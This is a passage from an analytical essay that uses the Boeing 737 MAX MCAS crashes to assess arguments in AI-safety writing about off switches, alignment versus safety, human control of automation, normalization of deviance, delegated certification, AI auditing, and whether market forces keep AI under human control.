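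Theoretical work on off switches offers a more useful comparison. In one model, a robot has reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants and treats the attempt as evidence of what they want. A pilot's hard pull on the column was evidence that the nose was too low, but MCAS made no use of it. But pilots also pull hard when flying into a stall, so software that stopped whenever a pilot pulled hard could not have done the job Boeing wanted.

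Boeing fixed the problem by limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. Pilots still could not turn MCAS off with the control column, and letting them do so would have defeated its purpose.

Automation that gives way too easily can also be dangerous. In 1994 an Aeroflot Airbus crashed in Siberia after the captain let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy's steady pressure on them disconnected part of the autopilot. A light came on, but no alarm sounded and the pilots did not notice. MCAS largely did not give way to human correction, but the 737 MAX pilots also did not know what the automation was doing.

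### MCAS as an aligned system with bad data

Another argument is that MCAS proves an aligned system can kill people. Researchers often call a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, and safe if it does not hurt anyone. On this reading, MCAS was aligned because it lowered the nose when its data indicated that the nose was too high, as its designers had intended. It still caused two crashes because the sensor was wrong.

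The argument anticipates three objections:

- MCAS was not AI. Its supporters reply that engineers could have built the same function with a neural network.
- The aircraft as a whole, including the sensor, did not do what anyone wanted. They accept this but say that MCAS itself was still aligned.
- The designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore false data. They reply that this standard requires the system to get things right, which is closer to safety than to alignment.

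The June 2016 test flight weakens the third reply, because MCAS kept undoing the pilot's trim even with a working vane. MCAS worked as Boeing had programmed it, but it did not meet all of Boeing's own requirements.

Aircraft vanes had broken many times before, and Boeing's engineers had asked in 2015 what would happen if one failed. Yet supporters also describe the sensor failure as an unlikely event for which the designers were not exactly to blame. Their reading wrongly assumes that Boeing designed MCAS to stop the aircraft from crashing. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) considered it very plausible that MCAS was not meant as stall protection, though mainly because Boeing had repeatedly said so. The European flight tests, in which the MAX stayed stable without MCAS, are better evidence.

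It is also unclear whose wishes should count when a system serves its designers but works against its users. Boeing's engineers wanted the column to feel heavier at high angles of attack, while the pilots of flight 610 wanted the nose to come up.

Good intentions do not make a system safe if it acts on false information. That general conclusion holds without MCAS, but the case is a poor standard example of it because the design was faulty as well as the data. Treating the crashes as bad luck with a sensor also removes the reason to ask why Boeing had not told the pilots about MCAS.

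### Autonomy without an informed pilot

Tallam takes the opposite view and presents MCAS as misaligned autonomy. He correctly criticises the reliance on one sensor, the pilots' training and the force they had to apply to the control column. He also says that MCAS did not account for normal reaction times. Boeing had made an assumption about reaction times, but it was too optimistic.

Some of Tallam's technical description is wrong. The vane measured angle of attack, not pitch, and the MAX was not aerodynamically unstable in the way the paper describes. Tallam groups MCAS with Tesla's Autopilot as "AI-driven" but later, accurately, calls it a "static rule-based system". Tallam also defines "goal misgeneralization" as the misuse of a learned objective in new conditions and applies the term to both systems, although MCAS had no learned objective.

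This confusion affects the remedy Tallam proposes. Tallam lists the lack of adaptive learning among MCAS's failures and recommends "real-time corrective learning" for critical systems, along with multiple sensors. The repaired MCAS has a second sensor but still does not learn. Software that changed its behaviour in service would be harder for pilots to understand and for the FAA to certify, so the MAX is evidence against recommending corrective learning.

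In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, plots automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can have high levels of both. He puts MCAS where automation is high and control is low, a region he labels "excessive automation". Boeing's repair supports treating the two separately, because it kept the automation and gave pilots more control. The label fits less well, because the MAX needed a function like MCAS to meet the certification rules, and MCAS automated only one narrow task.

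*A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) asks whether Boeing could design a version of MCAS that gave people meaningful control and still let the MAX qualify as the same type as the 737 NG. The aircraft that returned to service in 2020 suggests that it could. It gave pilots more control and remained the same type as the NG, but it required simulator training, which Boeing had promised airlines they would not need.

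*Accidental autonomy* (University of York, 2019) is one of the earliest of these accounts and the most useful on the question of disclosure. In it, John McDermid, who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, argues that MCAS was in effect autonomous even if Boeing never thought of it that way. He concentrates on handover, when a person has to take control back from a machine, and writes that pilots need both knowledge and time to do this.

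The crew of flight 610 had some time to respond but had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew had Boeing's notices, but little time before the trim wheel became too stiff to turn.

McDermid also applies the principle that "ought implies can". If safety depends on pilots doing something, the designers must make sure they can do it. When Boeing rated MCAS failures, it counted on pilots responding quickly, so it had a duty to give them what they needed to do so. McDermid wrote before all the investigations had finished and declined to assign blame, but later evidence supports this part of his argument.

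### Gradual drift or deliberate calculation

Barkett and colleagues focus more on the company than on the software. They cite the MAX, the Challenger space shuttle and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as examples of the normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea to explain how NASA came to accept damage to the seals on the shuttle's rocket boosters. Each flight that survived the damage made it look more normal, until competent people believed that a dangerous launch was safe.

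The paper contrasts gradual drift with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly weigh the benefits and drawbacks of breaking a safety rule. It identifies four mechanisms behind drift. The evidence for each is uneven in the MCAS case.

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence from MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People come to see safety work as an obstacle | Strong: Boeing's leaders wanted to avoid simulator training |
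| False assurance from past success | People take the absence of an accident as proof of safety | Weak: no series of harmless false activations preceded the crashes |
| Structural secrecy | The division of work keeps information from those who need it | Strong: Boeing's technical pilots and an FAA safety engineer did not know about the redesign |
| Erosion of independent oversight | A regulator comes to rely on the company it oversees | Mixed: the FAA delegated more and more work, but also lacked information |

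The second row shows the main difference from Challenger. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, whereas airlines flew the MAX for 17 months before the first known false activation on a passenger flight. The assumption about pilots' reactions is a better candidate for false assurance. Boeing had used it on earlier aircraft, including 737s on which pulling the column stopped the trim, and applied it again to MCAS, which pulling the column did not stop.

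The paper also oversimplifies the history. It says that Boeing expanded MCAS and made it rely on one sensor, with an assessment of each change. But an engineer had already asked about relying on a single sensor in December 2015, before the expansion. Boeing's pilots evaluated the failure again after the redesign, but the joint review found no documented safety analysis of the low-speed software. The paper also says that FAA managers overruled their engineers, but the best-known dispute of this kind on the MAX was about protecting its rudder cables, not MCAS.

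The 2013 minutes are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the paper's argument, because the employees deliberately chose a description of MCAS that would avoid extra certification and training work.

But it does not match the amoral calculator either. In the published notes, the group does not weigh the savings against the risk of a crash, and nothing in them suggests that the group thought MCAS was dangerous. The employees recorded their plan in a company database and asked an authorized representative to approve it, and they would probably have been more discreet if they had believed they were breaking a safety rule.

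The minutes are therefore consistent with both deliberate calculation about training and sincere confidence about safety. Drift is a more convincing explanation of what happened next. Boeing made MCAS stronger in 2016, but the old description remained in use, and Forkner later cited the FAA's earlier agreement as a reason to keep MCAS out of the training report. This was drift if he still believed that MCAS was irrelevant to normal flight, but closer to calculation if he understood that the agreement no longer applied.

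Whether the employees were cynical or sincere affects what would have helped. Barkett and colleagues argue that new rules are unlikely to be enough on their own, because organizations drift towards disaster while following the rules they have. But the later duty to disclose any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command would have directly prevented the 2013 plan in either case.

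The paper also proposes that researchers distinguish drift from learning by checking whether a company revises its safety policy in response to new safety information or to its competitors. Applied to MCAS, this test gives a mixed result, because a company can learn about its product while becoming less open about it. Boeing changed the software in 2016 in response to safety information, after test pilots found poor handling near the stall, but it chose how to describe the software because of training costs.

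### Delegated certification and developers' own tests

Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing's certification work with the way AI companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests. The analogy is fair in one respect, because in both cases the people who judge the product work for the company that wants to release it.

Boeing's authorized representatives had to apply federal rules, and the FAA could take the work back, so Boeing had less freedom than a company that both writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. The MAX case therefore cannot show how well such self-regulation works, but it gives little reason to expect better results from weaker supervision.

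*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the case to argue that AI companies need independent auditors. It says Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX", but that figure needs a clearer source before it is used. The inspector general counted certification plans, not parts, and found that Boeing had authority over about a third of them in late 2013 and 87 percent by late 2016. Neither count shows how much of the delegated work was risky, since one unfamiliar function could bring down the aircraft even if the company had safely approved hundreds of familiar parts.

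An independent auditor who saw only the documents that Boeing gave the FAA would probably have missed the danger too. Barkett and colleagues come closer to the lesson of the MAX when they recommend evaluators who are funded by someone other than the developer and whose access does not depend on its cooperation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that governments struggle to match private salaries, and that this supports using private auditors under public oversight. The FAA did lack specialists, but its delegation system was itself an attempt to use private expertise under public oversight, so the MAX case both supports that approach and shows its risks. How well it worked for AI would depend largely on who chose and paid the auditors.

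### When the buyer is not the supervisor

The case bears most directly on the argument that companies will supply automation people can control because buyers want it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that market forces will be the main reason people stay in charge of AI. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," the essay says, though it adds that regulation should help.

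Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, credits the company's emphasis on safety with reassuring corporate customers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn) also links that emphasis to the company's success with large businesses. But buyers can feel reassured about a product they cannot check, as airlines were reassured that the MAX would handle like the 737s they already had.

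Airlines chose the MAX and negotiated its price, but pilots had to supervise its automation and take control when the software failed. Some airlines wanted low training costs badly enough to write them into their contracts, and Boeing could satisfy these customers by giving pilots less to learn.

Airlines also want to avoid crashes, and some did ask for more training. Lion Air considered simulator training until Boeing talked it out of the idea. In 2026, Southwest and United refused new aircraft with faulty navigation software because of its possible effects on their crews. An informed buyer can sometimes act for its pilots, which suggests that missing information mattered at least as much as the difference in interests.

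The two problems reinforced each other. An airline that expected short training to save it money had less reason to ask what the course left out. Pilots had more reason to ask, and some had unions that could have pressed their employers, but they had not heard of MCAS.

*AI as Normal Technology* cites self-driving cars to support its case, finding that companies with better safety records have done better commercially. That is weaker evidence about a product like the MAX, which airlines buy and their pilots supervise. Waymo and Cruise ran the cars they developed, so they suffered directly when something went wrong, and Tesla's customers usually supervise the cars they buy.

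The best reply is that MCAS is a poor model for AI. It was simple fixed code that almost never acted, so airlines had little chance to notice a fault. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 flights, an airline with ten aircraft that each fly five times a day has about an 83 percent chance of seeing no fault in its first year. A company that uses an AI tool with a 1 percent error rate 1,000 times a day will see about ten errors daily. It can complain or buy another product long before anyone gets hurt.

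*Thoughts on AI safety* (2023) sorts risks by whether the free market reduces or magnifies them, and the MAX had both kinds. Airlines would punish Boeing for crashes, but they also rewarded it for keeping pilot training short. There is good reason to trust buyers to punish frequent, visible errors, but that does not help with rare and severe ones, and more complex software may have more of those.

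Defenders of the market can also say that the MAX was not a fair test of it, because airlines were not fully informed either. Some knew that MCAS existed, but not how a single faulty vane could make it behave. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay itself accepts that consumers find safety hard to judge and that markets often fail without regulation. On this view, the case supports requiring sellers to disclose more, and informed buyers' choices would then be enough to make products safe.

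Since the crashes, Congress has required more disclosure to the FAA, and Boeing has paid heavily in compensation and fines. A manufacturer now has more to lose by staying silent, which answers part of the objection. But the disclosure requirements do not cover what Boeing tells pilots. Even a fully informed airline might choose the shorter training course if it thought the risk was small, and its pilots would have to fly with only that training.
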